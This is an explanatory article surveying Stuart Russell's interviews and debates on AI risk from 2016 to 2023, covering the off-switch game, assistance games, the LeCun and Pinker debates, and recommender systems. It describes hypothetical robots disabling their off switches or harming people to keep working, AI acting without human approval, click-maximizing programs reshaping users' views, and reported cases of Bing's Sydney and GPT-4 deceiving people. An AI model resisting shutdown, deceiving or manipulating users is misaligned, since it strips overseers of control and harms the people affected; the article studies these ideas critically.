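# Stuart Russell's interviews and podcast appearances on AI risk, 2016 to 2026

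## First warnings and a proposed remedy, 2016 and 2017

Stuart Russell, who teaches computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, is one of the best-known researchers to argue that people could lose control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. It is used at more than 1,300 universities in 118 countries, according to the author's note in *Human Compatible*, Russell's later book for general readers. The textbook's first edition, from the mid-1990s, already discussed what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. Since 2016 Russell has put that question to general audiences on podcasts, on stage and eventually in court. He argues that a very capable machine will do harm if it pursues an objective that people have stated badly. His proposed remedy is to build machines that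 are uncertain what people want and have to find out. He had presented both the problem and the remedy by the spring of 2017, in a long podcast interview and a short talk.

### The Making Sense interview

Sam Harris, an author and podcast host trained in neuroscience, released his conversation with Russell on his *Making Sense* podcast on November 23, 2016. Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and other famous people then warning about AI did not do AI research, so those who did could dismiss them as outsiders. Harris (2016), also an outsider, thought AI researchers would find it harder to dismiss a computer scientist, especially one whose textbook they had probably studied.

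Russell's first point was that the worry is as old as the field. Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, voiced it more than once in 1951. In a Manchester lecture, he said he expected thinking machines to overtake people quickly and, at some stage, to take control. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), a BBC radio talk that May, he allowed that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but added that even so "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Russell has often quoted that sentence, usually without its context. In the full script, Turing described the danger as "remote but not astronomically remote" and thought that, if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. The quotation is good evidence that the idea did not begin with Musk or Hawking, but it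 is not evidence of when the danger might arrive.

Russell next warned of what he calls the gorilla problem, in which a species that makes something smarter than itself may lose control of its own future. The ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to the more intelligent line that became humans, and gorillas now survive only as far as humans let them. The analogy has an obvious gap, since gorillas did not design humans and could not have chosen what humans would want. Russell seems to know this. In public he uses the analogy to produce what he calls a "queasy feeling", then says that the only remedy to follow from that feeling is giving up AI, and looks for a more exact account of what goes wrong.

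Russell found an early warning in the work of Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) discussed programs that learned checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, beat the people who had programmed them. He concluded that people must check whether the purpose they give a machine is the one "which we really desire" or only a "colorful imitation" of it. One of his examples was a bottle factory set to maximum productivity, which could make so many unsold bottles that it bankrupted its owner before anyone thought to stop it.

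Wiener limited his warning to machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that people cannot step in once the machines have started, a condition Russell tends to drop. If people can always step in, a wrong purpose is a nuisance they can correct. Russell therefore needs a separate argument that stepping in will fail. He already had one, and he gave its best-known version in a TED talk a few months later.

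Russell illustrated the danger of giving a machine the wrong purpose with the legend of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got exactly that, and starved. Russell's King Midas problem is the harm that results when a machine achieves exactly the objective people gave it and that objective was wrong. He told Harris that genie stories have the same moral, which is why the third wish is always to undo the first two. Wiener had used W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. A modern example is a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, a goal everyone shares but one that doesn't rule out experimenting on people without their consent.

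Russell used tax law to answer the objection that people could simply add whatever clause a machine's objective was missing. Legislators have a great deal of practice at writing tax rules and every reason to get them right, yet taxpayers of ordinary intelligence still find loopholes. A machine much cleverer than the drafters would find more. By then people would be playing a "chess match for the whole world" against a better player. The tax analogy is one of his stronger ones because it needs no premise about future technology. It does assume that the machine would search for loopholes as hard as a taxpayer does, which depends on how people build it.

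Russell disagrees with his own field about the usual design for AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls this the standard model and traces it from Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and take the ends as given, to the twentieth-century theory of expected utility. In that theory, a rational agent picks the action whose outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by their probabilities. Route finders and programs that learn from rewards work this way, and economists, statisticians and control engineers make the same assumption. It does no harm in Go, because the rules fix what counts as winning. But Russell argues that in the real world people have very little chance of writing the objective down completely, and that the better the machine, the more thoroughly it will pursue whatever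 they did write.

Russell's argument did not depend on such machines being close. He told Harris that nobody knew how to make a machine do creative science.

Harris also asked Russell about the physicist David Deutsch's view that a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people at nearly everything, would have better ethics too. If Deutsch is right, much of the problem goes away, and the idea has some support, since people have often improved their morals by learning more about the world. Russell was not reassured. *If We Succeed* gives his reasons most plainly, and the dangerous objectives it describes are the ones people put in. Being good at reaching a goal gives a machine no reason to swap it for a kinder one. The comparison with gorillas also counts against Deutsch's view, because humans know far more about ethics than gorillas do and have still taken most of their forest.

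The free recording ends there, and the rest is for subscribers only. In his notes, Harris mentions one story he and Russell discussed, E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), about people who have left every practical task to a machine and cannot live without it. Russell later made the worry about this kind of dependence a separate theme, which he called enfeeblement.

### The coffee robot and the three principles

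In January 2017, between the podcast and the TED conference, Russell gave a talk called *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017) to specialists at a conference of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The slides contain most of what he told the TED audience in April, including the jokes.

In *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) covered Turing, the gorillas, Wiener and Midas in under eighteen minutes. He said the modern name for Midas's trouble was "the value alignment problem", meaning the problem of making a machine's objectives match what people want. He used the phrase without reservation, but by 2026 he regretted the word "alignment".

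The new element for a general audience was a robot whose only job is to fetch the coffee. If it plans well enough to consider how it might fail, it will recognize that somebody could switch it off. It therefore has a reason to disable its off switch and resist anyone else who might stop it from fetching the coffee, even if nobody programmed it with a survival instinct. As Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", a line he asked the audience to repeat to themselves three times a day. This argument supplies the reasoning that Wiener's condition needed. Turing had imagined cutting the power at strategic moments, but a machine with a fixed objective and enough foresight would anticipate this.

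Russell then gave three principles for a different kind of machine.

1. Altruism: the robot's only objective is to realize human values, by which he meant whatever people would prefer their lives to be like. It puts no value on its own existence, unlike the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which have a law telling them to protect themselves.
2. Humility: the robot does not know what those values are.
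3. Learning from human choices: what people do is the robot's main evidence of what they prefer.

The mathematics behind the principles is a game that Russell and his Berkeley colleagues called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and later generalized under the name assistance games. The two players, a human and a robot, receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what it depends on. In the January slides, Russell wrote that under the best play the robot has an incentive to ask before acting and the human has an incentive to teach. Both incentives follow from the shared payoff and the robot's ignorance, without anyone having to program in the asking or the teaching.

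Russell expected the audience to object to the third principle, since people behave badly and a robot that copied them would too. He answered that the robot should infer people's motives and need not imitate their actions. For example, it could infer that a passport official who takes bribes to pay school fees wants to educate the children, and help with that. The robot must also allow for mistakes. Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to a computer in 2016, played moves that lost the game, but that doesn't mean he wanted to lose. To infer preferences from behavior, a machine needs a model of the limits of human thinking, which Russell admitted would be very complicated. He thought the hardest part was that there are so many people. In one of his examples, a household robot refuses to cook for its hungry owner and leaves because people in South Sudan need help more.

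Russell said the only way to get rid of the queasy feeling would be to give up AI, and "I'm not having that", because of the benefits and because he was an AI researcher. (In 2023 he would support a pause.) He offered two grounds for optimism. The first was that people have written down an enormous amount about what they do and how others react to it, so a machine has plenty to learn from. The second was that companies have a financial incentive to build machines that understand what people value. He gave the example of a domestic robot that has hungry children to feed and finds the fridge empty. It might cook the family cat because it doesn't understand that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. After one headline about this, he said, nobody would buy a domestic robot again.

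The commercial argument works only for failures that customers can see, in products too limited to harm more than the cat. A machine that behaved well in every kitchen until it was capable enough to get away with behaving badly would sell well until then. The coffee robot poses this kind of danger because its objective has a flaw that starts to matter when the robot gets good at planning.

### The off-switch calculation

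Russell told the TED audience he could prove that people are better off with a machine built on his principles than without it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote with three colleagues, had given the proof in the same month as the Harris interview. In the game, a robot considering an action can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

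In an example with invented numbers, a robot's action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot waits, and the human always knows which case is real, the human permits the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore does best by waiting and leaving the switch alone. Waiting is worth 4 more than acting at once because the human prevents an expected loss of 0.4 × 10.

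| Robot's belief that the action is good | Human | Act at once | Switch off | Let the human decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | never errs | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 100% | never errs | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 60% | errs half the time | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 99% | errs 2% of the time | 9.8 | 0 | 9.7 |

In the second row the robot is certain, so deferring gains nothing. In the third the human's decision is no better than a coin toss, so deferring halves the value of acting, and the robot should go ahead. With these payoffs, the robot should defer as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 60% confident should defer to a human who is wrong less than 40% of the time, while one that is 99% confident should override anyone who is wrong more than 1% of the time.

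Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked Russell two questions on stage that both relate to this table. He wanted to know what would stop a superintelligent robot from reading, discovering that knowledge is better than ignorance, and rewriting its own goals. Russell replied that the robot is supposed to learn. "It'll only become more certain as it becomes more correct", he said, provided its designers make it interpret the evidence properly, for instance by allowing for books being mostly about kings, princes and other elite men. That answer holds in the second row of the table, because a robot that is certain and right does no harm by acting. But a robot that is certain and wrong sees the same numbers and has no more reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were franker about this problem than Russell could be in a minute on stage. They left the effects of a mistaken model to future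 work. They also noted that if the robot can learn about human preferences from some other source, it may have an incentive to disable the switch first, go and learn, and then decide for itself, which is close to what Anderson described.

Anderson also asked why one could not just hardwire the machine to comply whenever any human tries to switch it off. "Absolutely not", said Russell. He gave the example of a self-driving car taking a five-year-old to preschool, where nobody wants the child to be able to shut the car down in traffic. He said the more rational the person, the more willing the machine should be to let them switch it off. This is the third row of the table, and the 2016 paper has the same example with a toddler. The answer is sensible for toddlers, but it lets the machine judge who is rational, so an adult it mistakes for a child or wrongly considers irrational loses the ability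 to switch it off.

The theorem itself is modest. It holds for a single decision. The robot must care only about the human's payoff, and the human must know what the action is worth to them and approve it exactly when that is not negative. Asking costs nothing. Under those conditions waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks both a good and a bad outcome possible. For a human who makes mistakes, more often on trivial matters than on grave ones, and a robot whose belief about the action's worth follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the authors derived the robot's incentive to wait:

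Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′ is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better, E is the average over the robot's belief, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot should wait when Δ is positive. It has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and when the human's decisions track what is really good for them. The second term is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random.

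Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but a designer who makes it as uncertain as possible makes it useless. The researchers also found that excess uncertainty reduces the robot's value more as the number of possible actions grows.

Russell's claim at TED to have a proof was accurate for the toy case, which he called "a very simple example" and a first step. He had been more exact in January, when he presented "provably beneficial AI" on a slide as a research program: define a formal problem, assume a machine that solves it very well, prove that people are better off with the machine, and move the assumptions step by step toward reality. He labeled the general result a "desired theorem" on the same slide.

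### When the machine knows more

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the prediction that opened Russell's TED talk, that machines would read everything people have ever written and make better decisions because they had more information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-wrote, dropped the assumption eight years after the original paper and gave each side information that the other lacks.

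Their main example is a person who wants to delete some files with an assistant's help. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that is equally likely to be legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. The payoffs from running the code are these:

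| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to say no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Part of the gain comes from the person being able to infer, when asked, that the code is modern. So even with shared interests and a perfectly rational human, the best policy sometimes has the machine act without giving the human a chance to stop it.

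Garber and colleagues also proved that the machine can always defer if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. The 2016 theorem covers the first case, but Russell himself forecasts machines that know far more than people, which is closer to the second.

Between the extremes, obvious fixes such as giving the human more information can make the machine defer less often. In a variant with three system versions, the best assistant asks less often when the human can see the full version number instead of only its first digit. Letting the machine communicate slightly more can have the same effect. But if the machine can pass on everything it has observed, there is again a best policy in which it always defers.

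The assistant is not treacherous, because it is built to act alone only when that raises the payoff it shares with the human. In the file example, most users would probably thank it. But the authors point out that a payoff function may not capture everything a person cares about, and a machine that acts without asking in order to maximize an incomplete payoff recreates the King Midas problem. Their game still assumes a single round, a rational human and no penalty for asking questions, and they do not know how often such cases would arise in practice.

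## Long interviews and disputes with doubters, 2018 to 2021

### The Fridman interview

Russell seldom took general audiences through this mathematics. In his December 2018 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he stated the idea as a rule that a machine should never take the objective people give it as "gospel truth". A machine that does so would carry on with its plan even if people jumped up and down shouting that it was about to destroy the world.

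Fridman, an AI researcher born in the Soviet Union, remarked that the worst trouble of the twentieth century came from people who were certain of their objectives. Russell made a similar point about corporations. Some people argue, he said, that AI has already taken over the world in the form of companies, which use human beings as components and maximize quarterly profit at everyone else's expense. He held companies mainly responsible for the failure to deal with climate change. The comparison shows how a wrong objective can do harm without malice or machine consciousness. It is weaker evidence that people will lose control of AI, since governments can and sometimes do tax and fine companies.

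He also compared software with medicine. A surgeon with a bad idea for an operation finds out after three or four patients. A drug company may sell billions of pills before it learns that they cause heart attacks, which is why the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires trials in stages. Software reaches as many people as pills do, but no regulator protected the public from what Russell called "undergraduates with too much caffeine". Fridman suggested that the market might protect people instead, because they would abandon a harmful product. "We shall see", said Russell, who thought the product might first break the political system that markets depend on. He admitted that nobody had worked out what a first-stage trial of an algorithm would look like.

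Russell thought people might rely on AI too much even if they kept control of it and nobody misused it. He called this the WALL-E problem, after the film in which people live on a spaceship, watch television and let machines do everything. Books can explain sanitation, but people have had to run the sewers, so each generation has had to learn how. Russell estimated the total effort of passing on such knowledge at a trillion person-years, since a little over 100 billion people have ever lived and each spent about ten years learning what their civilization needed. The figure is rough because many of those people died as small children. Once machines can run things, people lose the main reason to learn, and Russell thought the loss would be almost irreversible.

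Russell said well-designed machines would recognize that people want autonomy and would sometimes decline to help, as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces. But he had also argued that machines should defer to people, and he expected people to insist on help because "we are short sighted and lazy".

In a podcast interview published in June 2020, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, objected to Russell's warning about enfeeblement because plenty of people learn things that are no use in their jobs. Russell replied that curiosity depends on culture, and that children who grow up alone in the woods do not take up physics. He had no solution, though he thought people might still be useful in work such as caring for children and the elderly. He said an orthopedic surgeon can draw on a trillion dollars of research, while a babysitter gets $6 an hour and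 food from the fridge, and he wanted decades of research into making people happy and good at caring for each other. Enfeeblement is the least tested of his warnings, because his evidence for it is mostly fiction and anecdote.

### Rutherford, Szilard and the forecast

Fridman asked why most people who build AI were not worried. Russell blamed motivated cognition, the habit of believing what one wants to be true, and told a story from nuclear physics. Physicists had known since the early twentieth century that atoms hold enormous energy, and in 1915 the chemist Frederick Soddy predicted that a pound of atomic explosive would match 150 tons of dynamite. But on September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, gave a speech dismissing talk of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilard read about the speech and thought of the nuclear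 chain reaction, in which each reaction releases neutrons that set off more.

The story is a good reason to distrust an expert who says something can never happen, but it is little help in predicting when something will happen. Szilard had his idea overnight, but physicists did not discover fission until 1938, and the first bomb exploded in 1945 after a huge wartime program. Russell also chose a case in which the doubter was wrong, and experts have dismissed many inventions that never arrived. He gave no evidence that Rutherford's motive was wishful thinking.

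Russell thought superhuman AI needed about half a dozen breakthroughs on the scale of Szilard's. He put AI researchers' median estimate for its arrival at 40 to 50 years and expected it to take longer. He complained to 80,000 Hours that his colleagues called him an alarmist even though most of them expected such machines sooner than he did.

Fridman wondered whether people would act only after an obvious disaster, as with Chernobyl. "I hope not", said Russell, "but I think we do have to look at history." He said countries had developed nuclear weapons without any oversight because they were already in an arms race and then a war. An AI chief executive later told him that it would take a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl to make people act.

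When asked whether he worried about being wrong, Russell said he worried about it all the time. He argues with himself, then searches the literature for anyone who has already had the idea or refuted it. He was then reading philosophers' 200-year debate about utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize the total of everyone's well-being. He had noticed that critics of each proposed formula found an absurd outcome it would lead to, much as critics of AI objectives do now. He also conceded that a proof about an idealized machine and person may not match the real world "in some crucial way".

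### The click-through argument

Russell's favorite evidence that wrong objectives already do harm comes from social media. A program that chooses what people see earns more when they click more. It can get more clicks by learning what people like, but Russell told Fridman that it can also do so by making their views more extreme, because people with extreme views are easier to predict and the program can then show them what they will click on. He thought there was a reasonable argument that this was helping to destroy democracy.

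The mechanism requires a program that maximizes clicks over time, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader clicks on 30% of moderate articles and 20% of angry partisan ones, but ten partisan articles turn the reader into a partisan who clicks on 60% of them. Over 100 articles, the moderate ones bring 30 clicks. The partisan ones bring 56, with 2 from the first ten articles and 54 from the remaining ninety. A program that considers only the next click will choose the moderate articles, but one that maximizes the total will turn the reader into a partisan, even without any concept of politics.

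Russell drew a similar distinction in 2020. Supervised learning, in which a program learns from past examples to predict what a person will click on, might narrow people's interests. Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward, would shift those interests, so he wanted companies to keep it out of recommendation systems. His argument depends on which kind of program the companies were running. He told 80,000 Hours that his account was "totally hypothetical" because he had not seen the code at Facebook or Google, but later in the interview he described the effect as something that had happened.

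Field experiments since then give him partial support at best. Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, switched a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarization did not measurably change. In a companion study, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues (2023) cut the content users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

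An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, did find an effect. Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of about 1,250 users for ten days during the 2024 US campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). Moving hostile partisan and antidemocratic posts up or down changed users' feelings about the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

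So the order of a feed can change how people feel, as Russell's mechanism requires. But in the X experiment the researchers chose the order, and none of the three studies tested whether a click-maximizing program learns to change people or whether those people become more predictable. The Facebook results do not rule out Russell's mechanism, since three months without the algorithm may not undo years with it. In 2020 Russell proposed a more direct test, which would give different groups different recommendation systems and measure whether their views become more extreme or they grow more accepting of violence.

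### The coffee robot on Facebook

The most direct challenge to Russell's best-known line came in a written debate on Facebook in 2019, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who then led AI research at Facebook, had written the article "Don't Fear the Terminator" with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that intelligence does not bring with it a drive to dominate, and that although evolution gave this drive to some social animals, engineers need not give it to machines.

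Russell replied with a toy model of his coffee robot. A person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of the person switching the robot off is *p*, the robot can expect 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. It therefore presses the button however small *p* is, even though it has no drive to dominate.

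LeCun answered that nobody competent would leave out the safeguards, just as nobody builds cars without brakes. Zador pointed out that attacking people is risky, because they retaliate. Both objections fit into the model. Let *c* be a penalty for pressing the button and *q* the chance that pressing it backfires and costs the robot its coffee. The robot now presses only if 1 − *q* − *c* is greater than 1 − *p*, or in other words if

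*p* > *q* + *c*

A large enough penalty or risk keeps the person safe. Russell replied that he had only described the model without these terms, and that changing a calculation does not refute it. That is fair, but he had made a broader claim in a *Vanity Fair* interview that LeCun quoted. There he said that a machine given "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself and will kill anyone who threatens it while it is fetching coffee. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who blogs at TurnTrout, later criticized both sides for missing the real question, which is how likely seeking power is to be the best strategy, given the real world and the objectives a machine might plausibly have.

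Russell had a better argument than the toy model: the penalty covers only what designers thought of, and a capable machine has other options. Zador had suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch, as a harmless alternative to killing people. Russell pointed out that he also wants to avoid a machine nobody can ever switch off.

LeCun said designers could keep correcting a machine's objective, as laws and education correct people, and that this would be easier with machines because engineers can rewrite them. If all else failed, he said, a second machine built only to stop the first would win. But the coffee argument also applies to corrections, because a robot that plans ahead will expect less coffee if somebody changes its objective. LeCun also argued that essentially no AI system was autonomous, since programs were trained in advance and then carried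 out their task without pursuing the objective any further. That was a fair description of AI in 2019, but it does not fit the AI agents that companies now sell.

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, mediated. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to humanity. Bengio thought it was not too early to start work, and he liked Russell's idea of machines that are uncertain about their objectives.

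In the same argument, LeCun wrote that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks years earlier. Russell asked why and answered his own question: "Because it was the wrong objective function." But when he retold the exchange on two podcasts in June 2020, he attributed that answer to LeCun. LeCun had actually called the episode unremarkable, since companies fix bad side effects when they appear. The example still counts against LeCun's claim that only very stupid people would give a powerful system a bad objective, though Facebook's ability to change the objective counts in his favor.

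### Reasons for not worrying

By 2020 Russell had collected about 28 arguments that AI was nothing to worry about, and he had stopped going through them in talks because they took too long. Some hardly needed an answer, such as the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Another was that superhuman AI is impossible, which he found odd coming from people trying to build it. He told 80,000 Hours that people would be shocked if the head of a cancer institute announced that nobody could ever cure cancer.

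Russell replied to the idea that an intelligent machine would naturally choose good goals by saying that the same learning program can master either winning or losing at chess, depending on which result earns the reward. He also liked an experiment by the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures and scored them by their top speed. As Russell tells it, Sims hoped for creatures that could run but got enormously tall trees that fell over.

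Wiblin pressed him with better arguments. One was that AI might become safer as it became more capable, just as airplanes became safer as they became larger. Another came from Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Russell's research center, who expected gradual progress that would give researchers time to find and fix problems. Russell thought they probably would, and called himself generally optimistic, but he pointed out that nuclear engineers had known exactly how dangerous their technology was and Chernobyl still exploded. When asked for the most likely way he could be wrong, Russell started talking about social media, and Wiblin interrupted to tell him, "This is all why you're right."

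Russell acknowledged that technical work remained. He had just finished the fourth edition of his textbook, which describes the standard model as wrong in its opening chapters and then covers methods that assume it, because the replacements did not exist. His three principles also had loopholes. The theory treats a machine's program as separate from the world it acts on, but a real machine could persuade someone to rewire it. Codebreakers exploit a similar gap when they get around an unbreakable code by measuring a building's electrical current. He had no theorem showing that it would be safe to run such a system on a hundred million powerful chips.

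Russell expected researchers to solve these problems if they put in the work. In its introduction to the episode, 80,000 Hours noted that the social and political problems might prove harder, including conflicts between people who each have a powerful AI, criminals who ignore the safe designs, and enfeeblement. When Russell explained the risk to John Delaney, a US congressman, Delaney immediately asked what legislation to pass, and Russell had no answer ready. He thought it made no sense to require machines built on his principles before anyone knew how to build them. He did want tests for recommendation algorithms and a ban on machines that pose as people.

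### The debate with Steven Pinker

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who writes about human progress, had cited Russell as an expert who was not worried about AI. Russell corrected him at length in a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020).

Pinker doubted that "superintelligence" meant much more than "magic". He said that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be increased indefinitely, and that it does not bring with it a wish to dominate or to survive. An iPhone does not resist when its owner drops it in a toilet, and a bee dies to defend its hive. He thought the stories of machines that cure cancer by experimenting on everyone were self-refuting, because they need designers stupid enough to give a machine one goal and control of the planet without testing it. Even a car, he said, has brakes as well as an engine. He argued that if a tiny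 chance of extinction justifies any effort, people should also prepare for toxic killer gerbils. He also thought worrying could do harm, and said that fear had held back nuclear power, which could have slowed climate change.

Russell said he would worry about the gerbils too if governments and companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding them. He agreed that intelligence has many dimensions and that chimpanzees have better short-term memory than people, but said this has not helped them much. Progress comes from removing the simplifications that make a game like Go easy for a computer, such as a fully visible board, known rules and a few hundred moves. A machine that could plan as well without those simplifications would outmaneuver generals and chief executives.

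Russell called the contrast between one goal and many a red herring, because any list of goals amounts to a single ranking of possible futures. Even a list of a thousand goals would leave things out. Nobody would think to include the color of the sky, but most people would mind if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. An optimizer tends to push things missing from the list to extremes when doing so helps it achieve the listed goals. This answers Pinker's point about brakes, provided the machine is powerful enough to reach those extremes.

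Russell did not think testing would settle the matter either. Intel, he said, ran billions of tests on its Pentium chip and missed an error in multiplication (the error was actually in division). Testing a superintelligent machine would mean simulating everything it might do to the world. Pinker replied that if the world is too complicated for engineers to foresee what a machine will do, it is also too complicated for the machine to outwit everyone. Russell granted that no machine could predict a person's life a century ahead, but said it would not need to. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who compares the fossil fuel industry to an AI system with a badly designed objective that has already outwitted the rest of humanity. Pinker offered a simpler explanation, that people like energy, fossil fuels are convenient, and nobody has had to pay for the damage.

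Russell and Pinker were closer on the forecast than on anything else. Russell was reasonably confident that superintelligent AI would arrive by the end of the century, but he did not find it "particularly plausible" that it would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either restrict the technology or learn to make it safe. He said that he and Pinker both predicted sunny weather but disagreed about how to make sure of it. Russell thought engineers prevent accidents by describing them in advance. Pinker thought these accidents were too far-fetched to deserve the attention of clever people who could be working on climate change or pandemics.

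### The Reith Lectures

In 2021 the BBC invited Russell to give the Reith Lectures, its annual radio series by a leading thinker. He was the first computer scientist chosen, according to *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021) from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which he founded at Berkeley. He gave four lectures in different parts of Britain and took audience questions at each. Interviewers usually kept him to the control problem, but in this series he could devote one lecture to warfare and another to jobs before returning to his remedy.

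Russell had sketched his case against autonomous weapons in his conversation with Pinker. Pinker thought smarter weapons might kill fewer people than artillery and bombing had. Russell saw some truth in that but worried that a small group could launch a million armed drones. There are perhaps a hundred million Kalashnikov rifles in private hands, but each needs a person to carry it. He estimated that armies in the Second World War fired about 3,000 bullets for every person killed, at a cost of roughly $1,000 in today's money, and thought a drone that finds and kills its own target could cost far less. This danger does not depend on superintelligence or on a machine escaping control.

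Around the time of the lectures, he also gave Prospect, a British magazine, a new example of a machine that changes its customers. If a company told a machine to sell more fertility treatment, the machine might encourage people to put off having children so that more of them would need the treatment later, and the people who built the machine might never know.

In the fourth BBC lecture, *AI: A Future for Humans*, Russell saw similarities to his new model in menus, market research and democracy. A restaurant prints a menu because it does not know what the customer wants, and a country holds elections for the same reason. He suggested that machines built on this model would be cautious and disturb as little as possible.

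He also compared companies to machines again. In the first lecture, he said it was silly to blame corporations for maximizing profit, because "we're the ones who wrote the rules", according to *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, a summary on a socialist website.

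## The turn to regulation, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A few months later, Russell told *Radio Davos*, a World Economic Forum podcast, that the world was paying attention to AI "in a way that it never has before". The chatbot brought him a larger audience, but it did not fit the King Midas problem, his usual explanation of the danger. In that explanation, engineers write down the machine's objective, whereas nobody gives a chatbot a list of goals or knows which goals it ends up with, if any.

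### Goals that nobody wrote down

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which Russell describes as an enormous circuit with perhaps a trillion adjustable parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the circuit predicts the next word in human-written text well, such as "birthday" after "happy". Engineers still choose the objective, which is accurate prediction, but it is hard to see how that objective could ruin anyone the way Midas's wish for gold ruined him.

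Russell appeared on Sam Harris's podcast on March 7, 2023, with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning. The topics that Harris (2023) lists for the episode, *The Trouble with AI*, include "emergent goals", which arise in a system without anyone specifying them. Russell and Marcus agreed on many of the weaknesses of language models but differed on which danger to put first. In an essay later that month, Marcus wrote that he was less worried in the near term about superintelligence than about "mediocre AI", unreliable systems that huge numbers of people use. Russell was not too concerned about GPT-4, the current model, going rogue either, because it seemed bad at long-term planning, but he worried about what would happen once researchers fixed that. He called language models a piece of the puzzle of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or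 exceed people across the whole range of intellectual tasks. He told CNN (2023) that they could bring AGI a step closer.

Russell gave his fullest account of emergent goals on *Radio Davos*. He argued that people speak and write to get things. Politicians want office, academics want readers to accept their conclusions, and someone in a chat room may want a date. A circuit with the same goals would be good at producing the same kinds of sentences, so he thought it "a reasonable assumption" that language models acquire goals during training and then choose words to further them.

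His main example was Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which urged the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose for pages to leave his wife. When Roose tried to change the subject to baseball and garden rakes, Sydney gave him advice on buying a rake and then went back to declaring its love. Russell thought the natural explanation was that Sydney had a goal, though he admitted there could be others. A simpler explanation is that a language model predicts each word from the conversation so far, and several declarations of love make another more likely. The transcript alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

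Russell also said that GPT-4 had deliberately deceived a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The model claimed to have a visual impairment so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots off websites. The deception happened, but Russell left out that outside testers had set the task and carried out actions on the model's behalf.

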